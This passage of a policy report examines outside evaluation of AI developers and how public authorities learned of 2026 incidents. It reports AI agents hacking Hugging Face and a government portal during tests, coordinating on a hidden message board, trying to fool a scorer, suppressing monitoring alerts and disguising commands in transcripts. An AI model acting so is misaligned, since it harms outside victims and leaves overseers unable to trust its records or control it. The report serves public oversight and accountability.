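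Apollo may speak only with employees whom OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless it establishes the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may publish that fact and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

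The attestation rule sensibly helps keep misremembered details and offhand remarks from becoming published findings. But if an employee tells Apollo that a team skipped a safety check, Apollo can either look for records of the check, which OpenAI may not provide, or ask OpenAI to confirm the account, which would probably reveal who had spoken to Apollo.

### A worked example: Transluce

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a pilot that begins in early December 2026. Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. The team may use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and may read the models' raw reasoning. It also gets selected tests, a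 large number of transcripts and some safety documents. Transluce warns that this is not comparable to employee-like access.

In the third week, the team might suspect that one of OpenAI's tests misses a certain kind of deception, and that the problem is worst in the internal-only model. If the team then asked for the records of another test, OpenAI would decide whether to provide them and could refuse.

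Transluce can take the disagreement to its contact at OpenAI, then to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also raise concerns directly with the committee if the usual steps are not enough. None of these people is required to overrule the refusal. But Transluce can publicly report that it asked for the records and OpenAI declined, and explain how this affected its conclusions.

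Transluce then writes its report and has editorial control over it. OpenAI reads the report before release and asks Transluce to remove an internal document that supports the main finding. Transluce may tell readers if this restriction meaningfully affected its conclusions. But the agreement bars Transluce from publishing any results on internal-only models, so the public version would describe the milder problem in the released models and leave out the worse one in the internal-only model.

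The complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee, so somebody outside OpenAI's management will know about both. Under the White House Accord, this kind of body should also make sure that management fixes the problem. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but a finding that delayed an important model could reduce the value of the foundation's large stake in OpenAI. The foundation's directors may well put safety first, but the public couldn't tell whether they did.

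Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment and broader access in early 2027, but have not settled the details. Transluce also says that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of public oversight, and its own terms support that view.

### Who receives the findings

The table compares the announced terms using the five questions about accountability set out earlier.

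| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI and METR | OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI and Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can demand information? | METR has broad access, with three exclusions | Apollo can ask; OpenAI may withhold on stated grounds | METR chooses what to study within one training run | Transluce can ask; OpenAI decides | No right to demand it announced |
| Who sees the full findings? | METR and Anthropic | Apollo and OpenAI | No recipient outside METR and OpenAI announced | Transluce, OpenAI and the board committee | Mainly OpenAI's researchers |
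| Who sets the standard? | METR for its findings; Anthropic for its own safety thresholds | Apollo, on four agreed claims | METR, within the agreed scope | Transluce, when judging OpenAI's tests | No standard announced |
| Who can impose a consequence? | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI and possibly the committee | OpenAI |
| How can the public remove or overrule those who decide? | No means announced | No means announced | No means announced | No means announced | No means announced |

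The announced terms do not require anyone to send the full findings to a public regulator, or expressly permit an evaluator to do so. The evaluators have published only summaries of their contracts, so an unannounced clause might conceivably do either. This seems unlikely, because announcing such a clause would be good publicity for everyone involved.

METR regularly deals with public bodies, including the EU AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute, and its *Featured Research* also lists membership of a Californian task force on cybersecurity. METR's staff can share general expertise with these bodies, but no announced term of the agreements lets them share what they read at Anthropic or OpenAI.

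A regulator with legal powers could instead approach the developer. The EU AI Office, for example, would now know what to ask for, because the evaluators have announced what they are examining and intend to say when redactions matter. This may be one of the more useful effects of the agreements.

Evaluators have also tried to agree on common conditions for their work. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, publishes a standard of minimum operating conditions called AEF-1. Transluce has promised to use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. This should make the pilot easier to compare with others, but it does not commit OpenAI to meeting the standard. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations. That may be right if OpenAI meant standards written specifically for staff working inside a company, but AEF-1 would have been an obvious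 place to start.

METR's agreement with Anthropic comes fairly close to Adan and colleagues' demanding standard of independence, described earlier. Transluce can choose how to analyse what it receives and write its own conclusions, but it cannot share its results on internal-only models with the public. The standard also requires that evaluators be able to repeat their work, which Transluce's six-week pilot does not guarantee.

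### METR's report on the pace of Anthropic's research

METR published a study on 5 November 2026 that shows how extensive redaction can be. Its staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI systems help build better AI systems, dangerous abilities might arrive before anyone has prepared for them.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's index of benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It guessed that about 80% of the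 acceleration came from the use of AI, but stressed how uncertain this was. It treated as very weak evidence the informal polls in which employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster.

The study gave the public information it could hardly have obtained otherwise. Anthropic had published a risk report in August, and METR, which also saw a private version, said that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's estimate was higher than the one Anthropic had released with a recent model because METR included newer, unreleased models. If METR had been bound by terms like Transluce's with OpenAI, it could not have published results on those models.

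METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, according to a German repost of its summary, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. It admitted that the public had to rely on its judgement more than METR considered ideal.

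METR reported no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck that would slow Anthropic down in the next 12 months, but added that its view had changed during the assessment and that it was not confident in the conclusion. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Readers therefore can't tell whether METR changed its mind because the evidence was thin or because there was good evidence on both sides.

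Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions. He wrote that details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the dangers METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. He also noted that the study had begun before the embedded programme and was separate from it.

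His argument about safety is plausible. If a technique doubles the speed of AI research, publishing it would undermine efforts to slow the industry down. But the technique would also be a valuable secret for a company about to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic was that month. Outsiders cannot tell whether safety or commercial interest led to a redaction that serves both.

The October agreement should allow less redaction, because it lets Anthropic redact only narrow categories such as customer data, privileged information and model architecture. It is unclear whether the causes of the acceleration would fall under one of these. METR's first report under the new terms will be better evidence than the announcement of how much Anthropic can withhold.

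METR can publish unwelcome conclusions, but it has no power over what happens next. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the company's argument that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. After the November study, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold of "dramatic acceleration" in its own Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic, which had written the threshold, would also decide whether it had crossed it, and McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy.

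### The dismissal of three OpenAI employees

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. The three say OpenAI punished them for speaking openly about safety or working with outside researchers, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI denies this and says the employees mishandled sensitive information.

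Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduced. He believed the real reason was his warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, implying that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. Wang warned that other employees who worked closely with outsiders could also be dismissed.

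OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that an internal investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the three researchers had described in an open letter. They said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They declined to discuss the details, saying that employment matters are private and that a public exchange would not resolve anything. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* printed the statement in full.

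Outsiders cannot settle which account is right. The former employees have described what OpenAI told them but can't prove its motives, and OpenAI has not said what information they mishandled. They worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to withdraw from METR, but so far it has not. Five weeks later it announced a new agreement with METR, although a narrower one than METR wanted.

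The effect on other employees may not depend on who is right. An embedded evaluator needs employees who will mention awkward facts that nobody wrote down. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI employees who know that METR's main contact lost his job, but not exactly what he did wrong, will probably say less to the next evaluator. OpenAI could reduce this caution without discussing the three cases by publishing a rule on what its staff may share with evaluators.

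### Trade secrets and security

An embedded evaluator may learn information that would be very valuable to a developer's competitors, and Reuters reported that developers worry about evaluators' staff taking such information to rivals. The worry is plausible because people do move between evaluators, funders and developers, as the careers described in the previous section show.

OpenAI set strict terms in an earlier pilot. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. OpenAI's staff accompanied them on site, and the devices they used never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose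 that it had done so. They had not verified OpenAI's claim that it had since fixed the flaws affecting its working safeguards.

This was a step back from METR's assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR could at least assure readers that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The November agreements restore something similar by allowing Apollo and Transluce to explain how redactions affected their findings. Readers are likely to trust a summary too much if its gaps are not disclosed.

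Critics of the November agreements focus on access to people. Von Arx said that the assessors' scopes were very narrow, only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not yet on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

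Both descriptions can be accurate, since evaluators can have deep access in a few places and none elsewhere. Mowshowitz's view of OpenAI seems about right. He was glad it had chosen credible partners when nobody was forcing it to, but thought it had not kept Altman's promise.

Security explains some of the restrictions better than others. It is a good reason to control devices, screen visitors and keep technical details out of public reports, and an understandable reason to withhold Slack messages, which are likely to include private information about customers and employees. It is a weaker reason for OpenAI to choose which employees an evaluator may interview. OpenAI has already approved the interviewers and can redact what they publish, so choosing the interviewees mainly adds control over what they find out.

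The case for secrecy is also weaker when the reader is a regulator. A competitor that learned what caused Anthropic's acceleration could use that knowledge to build models faster, but a regulator does not build models. Medical device manufacturers in the United States already have to show the Food and Drug Administration evidence they would not want a rival to see. Officials can leak information, and some leave for jobs in the industry, so a regulator would need security rules at least as strict as those for METR's six researchers. California has a proposal on unredacted findings, discussed later with the laws. Without such a law, the fullest accounts of what evaluators find will stay with the companies they examined and, in Transluce's case, with a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

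## What did public authorities learn from the 2026 incidents, and from whom?

In the summer of 2026, before that autumn's agreements, AI models under test broke into other organisations' computers. After such a break-in, the developer holds most of the evidence, including the records of what its models did. A public authority can learn little until the developer or the victim reports it, unless the authority knows there is something to ask about and has the legal power to demand answers.

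### Who found out first

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. OpenAI described earlier signs of trouble in a technical report on 26 August. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test need not stop. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software server. It took the server offline, reported the flaw to JFrog, the software's maker, and resumed its tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered.

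In computer security, it is routine to tell a supplier about a flaw in its product, but there is no comparable custom of telling a regulator when AI agents take over a server.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said it had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not yet know who was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, almost a week after the attack had ended. According to the blogger Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which reconstructs events from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials, heard that it had already done so, and realised that its own agents were the attackers. OpenAI announced this publicly on 21 July. Law enforcement therefore heard about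 the attack from the victim, before the developer knew that it was responsible.

The Australian case went more slowly. On 18 June an OpenAI agent got into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found out in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, twelve weeks after the intrusion. A parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October. Although the portal was its own, the government seems to have depended on OpenAI to find out about the intrusion.

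Anthropic made a similar disclosure on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's. According to Anadolu Agency, the company said its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April.

| Event | When the developer knew | When a public authority heard | By what route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations, from April | By 30 July | By 30 July | Anthropic's public disclosure |
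| Agents misbehave inside OpenAI's systems, May to early July | In part on 26 May, 27 June and 5 July | No notice announced; public in August | OpenAI's conference talk and technical report |
| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal, 18 June | August | 10 September | Notice to the government as the affected party |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Suspicious activity on 19 July, its own responsibility on 20 July | By 16 July | Hugging Face's report to law enforcement, then OpenAI's announcement of 21 July |
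| OpenAI loses control of agents more than 80 times in testing | No full list of dates public | By 16 November | OpenAI's statement to California's attorney general |

Nearly all the dates on which the companies learned of these incidents come from the companies themselves. The dates may still be accurate. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that the on-call staff let the test continue, which a company inventing a chronology would probably have left out. But a regulator deciding whether a developer reported promptly would want to check the dates against internal messages and logs, and the outside investigators OpenAI gave access to that summer had no mandate to do so.

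### An investigation by invitation

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine how its agents had behaved, and separately brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who joined them on contract, wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The report is unusually frank about the terms of the work.

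The three investigators first expected to spend two days at OpenAI, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August, after they had raised questions in their first report about how it had put the data together. It invited them again on 15 and 16 August and gave them a fuller set of transcripts because, in their second report, they had pointed out gaps. The visits totalled six days. METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free credits to run OpenAI's models. The investigators worked from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw reasoning.

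OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything the three read dated from 7 July or later. They did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure, OpenAI's investigation of itself, or its planned fixes. They also did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out, and checking its claims was outside their scope. They could therefore say a good deal about what the agents did but very little about what OpenAI's managers knew or should have done. A regulator would care at least as much about the managers, because they are the people it can hold responsible.

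Some transcripts were so long that the investigators gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. Greenblatt later wrote, in a post quoted by Mother Jones, that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The data was also missing a small fraction of the activity connected with the attack. The investigators disclosed these limits themselves, which counts in their favour, but a court would probably want a person to have read the important passages.

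OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, except the general scope and terms of the engagement. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version. The investigators paraphrased some of the others. They certified that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

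Wijk and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that they had been conscious that their report might deter developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future. They said this had affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, although they stood by their substantive conclusions. Readers cannot tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher. An inspector with a legal right of entry would not have this concern, because their access would not depend on an invitation.

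### What the outsiders added

OpenAI had already disclosed the message board in its conference talk on 5 August. The outside report added that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had used the board, and that about 700 of them had gone on to join the attack. Some joined even though they had recognised in their reasoning that the attack fell outside their assigned tasks.

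The investigators also concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could try to fool it. This corrected a common account of the attack. On 3 August, 15 state attorneys general had written to OpenAI that its agent broke into Hugging Face to steal an answer key and cheat on its own test. Both versions describe cheating, but the difference matters for preventing another attack, because hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that are trying to manipulate the scorer.

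Public authorities may find the report's evidence on tampering the most useful part. The agents had extensively researched how to alter their own transcripts, and in roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, they had disguised some of the commands they ran. All of this was small in scale, but transcripts are what a regulator would demand after an incident, and a state lawyer with no experience of AI agents might easily have taken them at face value.

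The six days were never meant to be a full inquiry. METR has since set out what one would involve, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported. Investigators would try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs, ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and judge whether the developer's fixes dealt with the cause. This could take weeks or months and would require deep access. METR thinks narrower investigations are still worth doing first because they give the public basic facts sooner. The August report, which came out 44 days after the attack ended, is decent evidence for that.

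### The official inquiries

The attorneys general of the 15 states relied on reports by Reuters, the BBC and others, and on posts by Hugging Face and OpenAI, in the letter that the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) sent on their behalf on 3 August. They told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it could do so safely. They did not compel OpenAI to hand anything over, but they warned that a court might impose sanctions if the company failed to preserve evidence and litigation followed.

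Alabama went further on 21 August, when its Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena for all potentially relevant documents under the state's law against deceptive trade practices (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). By then the three private investigators had finished their last visit.

*California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) pointed out that the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry could take years. Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry into the breach in September. The European Commission used its new power to send binding requests for information.

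METR, a private evaluator, also testified to Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). METR could hardly have known this without the access that developers had given it. A private programme thus did roughly what its defenders promise, by telling elected representatives something about the industry that they could not easily have found out themselves.

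California's SB 53 requires developers to file incident reports but exempts those reports from public-records requests, so outsiders can't readily find out whether OpenAI filed one about Hugging Face. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, based his case on much older laws rather than on a breach of that reporting duty, and he obtained information from the company mainly by subpoena.

Bonta may have been better placed than other state attorneys general to learn about the incident. According to Politico, as relayed by Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), his office had been involved from the beginning. In 2025, as a condition of its restructuring, OpenAI had also signed a binding agreement with him that committed it to an internal committee that reviews the safety of each model. Shopifreaks is mainly a newsletter about online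 shopping, so its account needs some caution. If it is right, California had a contact at OpenAI and a binding agreement with the company before the attack, but Bonta still needed a subpoena.

### The California suit

California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served the subpoena on the 30th. On 16 November, the day OpenAI announced its agreements with four outside assessors, he sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it part-owns. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims.

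California alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about how safely it tests its models. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that one of the allegations concerns OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework, which calls for continuous monitoring. The state alleges that the company did not put this in place. If the claim succeeds, a voluntary policy will have given a public authority a standard that it can enforce in court, which is some support for the view that private programmes can prepare the way for public ones. It could also lead other developers to promise less, because a company that had said nothing about monitoring would have been harder to sue on this ground.

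The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms or endangers a community or a large number of people. The state must persuade the court that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of testing in this way, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI will presumably answer that it runs these tests to make its models safer, which is the purpose it gives in its technical report.

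Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also wants a penalty of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, about what METR spent in free credits during its six days. A court might count violations differently, for example by the number of customers OpenAI misled, and reach a much larger figure. For most purposes, though, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter more than the fine.

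According to the complaint, OpenAI "recently admitted" to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company reported these cases itself, and the state has not shown that each was an attack on somebody else's computers. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which could suggest that the other 79 were similar. OpenAI says it has not identified another as severe.

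Much of the story is undisputed. OpenAI accepts that its agents attacked Hugging Face and concedes, with hindsight, that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The parties disagree about whether the attack was foreseeable, whether OpenAI's public statements were misleading, and whether it obstructed the state's investigation. No court has ruled on any of this.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has identified. He denied that the company had stonewalled and said it had briefed the attorney general's office several times. Anthropic's disclosure in July lends some support to his point about the industry. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September he was examining Anthropic too. But other companies' accidents would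 not excuse OpenAI if it had misled the public about its own precautions.

California also has financial reasons to be lenient with OpenAI and Anthropic. AI attracted $366 billion of venture capital to the state in 2026, about half of it connected with the two companies, and the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Public bodies can therefore depend on developers financially too, even if no developer pays them for a particular test. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, and unlike a nonprofit evaluator, he does not need the company's permission to continue.

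### Did the state rely on the private investigators?

The state probably took some of the facts in its complaint from the outside investigators' published report. According to Headwaters Wire, the complaint gives figures of around 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 that attacked Hugging Face, both of which match the investigators' estimates. The state could have got these figures from OpenAI, but that is less likely because it complains that the company gave it little that was not already public.

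The complaint also draws on OpenAI's publications. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cites the company's October report that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. He also quotes a warning by current and former OpenAI employees about losing control of AI. The claim about the 80 incidents instead rests on an admission OpenAI made to a public official with the power to demand answers. Three researchers whose brief covered only a few weeks of activity would not have found this information.

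The private investigation seems to have helped the state describe the attack, but it helped much less in determining who was to blame. The investigators did not examine what OpenAI's staff knew before July or what they did about it, either because this was outside the scope or because they lacked time. The state has to rely on the company's own account of these matters until it can compel a better one.

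OpenAI has also used the investigation in its defence. In his reply to the suit, Pusateri listed steps the company had taken since July and said it had "commissioned and published a separate independent report", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the investigators, since no known law required it to. But the report did not examine OpenAI's conduct, so it is weak evidence that the company acted well.

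OpenAI gave the private investigators over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and they first visited two months before California served its subpoena. The state says its own demands produced blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. That account comes from a party to a lawsuit, and OpenAI disputes it. Even allowing for some exaggeration, the three investigators, all from nonprofits, appear to have seen far more of the evidence about the agents than California's attorney general did.

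Part of the difference has an innocent explanation. METR could not fine or sue OpenAI, so the company risked little beyond embarrassment by being open. Bonta could do both, and any competent lawyer would have told OpenAI to be careful about what it gave him. Private investigators may get candour because they cannot punish. If so, developers will tend to be most open with investigators who have little power to act on what they find, and METR would probably lose some of its access if it were given the power to impose penalties.

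A legal duty to admit investigators would remove much of the developer's choice. One reader made this argument in a comment on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. The commenter blamed OpenAI rather than the investigators for the restrictive terms, and wanted developers to give a neutral body the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have. If developers would not do so voluntarily, the commenter suggested, legislators should consider requiring it for incidents above a set severity. Investigators would then also not have to worry about being invited back, but legislators would have to find people who could do the work, and many of those people currently seem to be at METR and Redwood.

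The lawsuit is now the most likely way to get a fuller account of the Hugging Face attack. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that one possible benefit of the case was discovery, the stage at which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. That could show whether OpenAI's dates match its internal records. But if the parties settle before trial, as Myrow warned they might, much of that evidence may never become public.

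## How are programmes against a single hazard connected to the state?

Single-issue programmes mostly try to prevent harm, whereas the authorities that investigated OpenAI were reacting to an attack that had already happened. The programmes against hacking, engineered pathogens and images of child sexual abuse range from having close ties to the state to having almost none, and AI has made all of them more urgent.

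### Early access to hacking models

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 because its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fortune (2026) reported that the company feared a rise in large AI-driven cyberattacks that year. Anthropic withheld the model from general release and gave it to organisations that maintain important software, so they could repair flaws before similar models became common. It named 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft, and admitted more than 40 other organisations to the project.

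Anthropic also pays for most of Project Glasswing. The Paypers' *Anthropic to extend Project Glasswing access to UK banks* reports that Anthropic has committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value, since they are for its own product.

Members must meet Anthropic's security requirements. They run the model on their own software, check which of the reported flaws are real, and fix them or notify the code's maintainers. Members found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic thinks the true effect is at least five times larger, because only some members were surveyed. These are the company's own numbers, but even a much smaller total would be a considerable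 achievement.

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a larger scheme with three tiers, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Security teams that defend their own systems can apply for Defense Access. Red Team Access lets approved organisations stage attacks on systems they have permission to test. Specialized Access has the fewest restrictions and is for a small group allowed to test power grids, flight systems and the like. Glasswing members move into this tier.

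When Anthropic assigns an applicant to an access tier, it decides how much help with hacking that applicant can get from the model. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each of ten hacking challenges. With no special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. The model succeeded in four attempts under Defense Access and in 34 under Red Team Access.

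OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. The public version of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI plans to use Daybreak to widen access under looser safeguards. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ready to Offer Mythos to British Banks* (2026) contrasts Mythos, which can work through an attack on its own, with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, which is meant to assist security staff. Each company decides who qualifies for its own programme.

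### Banks and regulators that had to wait

Some public bodies were involved in Glasswing early. Britain's AI Security Institute had access to Mythos and found it better than earlier models at simulating multi-step attacks. The US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve reportedly summoned the heads of Wall Street banks to discuss the danger. JPMorganChase was already a member of Glasswing, and other large American banks soon got access.

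European banks did not have access to Anthropic's Mythos model, at least at first. CNA's *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* reported on 21 April that Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, wanted all institutions to have access, to keep competition fair and prevent misuse. A few days earlier, Anthropic's head for Britain had said that British institutions would get access within about a week.

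On 29 May, UK banks were still waiting for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said that Anthropic was willing to share it but that the matter had been "somewhat caught up in the process with the U.S. administration". He couldn't explain why the process differed from one company to another, according to CNA's *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*. The Bank of England can tell British banks to improve their defences, but it had no power to get them the model. Bailey also heads the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, and he argued that a purely national approach would fail because banks are so interconnected. It is hard to judge how much the delay mattered, since some security experts thought the fears about Mythos were exaggerated.

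Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing in June. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says this followed several weeks of close collaboration with its partners, the security industry, the US government and others. The new members operate in more than 15 countries and include suppliers of power, water and healthcare. But Anthropic named neither the organisations nor the countries, as ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* noted, so a British customer could not tell from the announcement whether her bank was included.

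Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports that in February the US administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, after the company refused to drop limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Yet Anthropic now reviews every applicant for Specialized Access together with the same government. It describes this as collaboration, which leaves it unclear whether officials can veto an applicant or insist on one.

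Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objects to the whole arrangement. She grants that people saw the decision to hold Mythos back as responsible, but argues that safety should not depend on which chief executive is in charge or whom he chooses to brief. The British banks' experience supports her, and also suggests that involving a government does not solve the problem if the people affected live under a different one.

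Anthropic may notice if a member misuses the model, because it generally requires members to let it retain data for monitoring. It also blocks some actions, such as deploying ransomware, even for approved red teams. Ordinary laws against hacking still apply. But if Anthropic wrongly turns away a hospital, and criminals later exploit a flaw the model would have found, the hospital has no announced right of appeal to anyone outside the company.

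### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories buy custom DNA by sending a manufacturer the genetic sequence they want. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus from chemicals, which showed that the technology could be misused. Private groups took the first steps to prevent this and developed screening software in the mid-2000s, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). In 2009 leading manufacturers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common protocol. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* reports that government guidance came after the industry's own measures.

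Under the protocol, a company compares each order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, it looks into the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. Gammack, who runs a DNA company, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that this is not enough, because screening costs money and a rival that skips it may win the order. Consortium members have only asked one another to comply. AI adds to the problem because it can help design sequences that look less like those of known pathogens and toxins.

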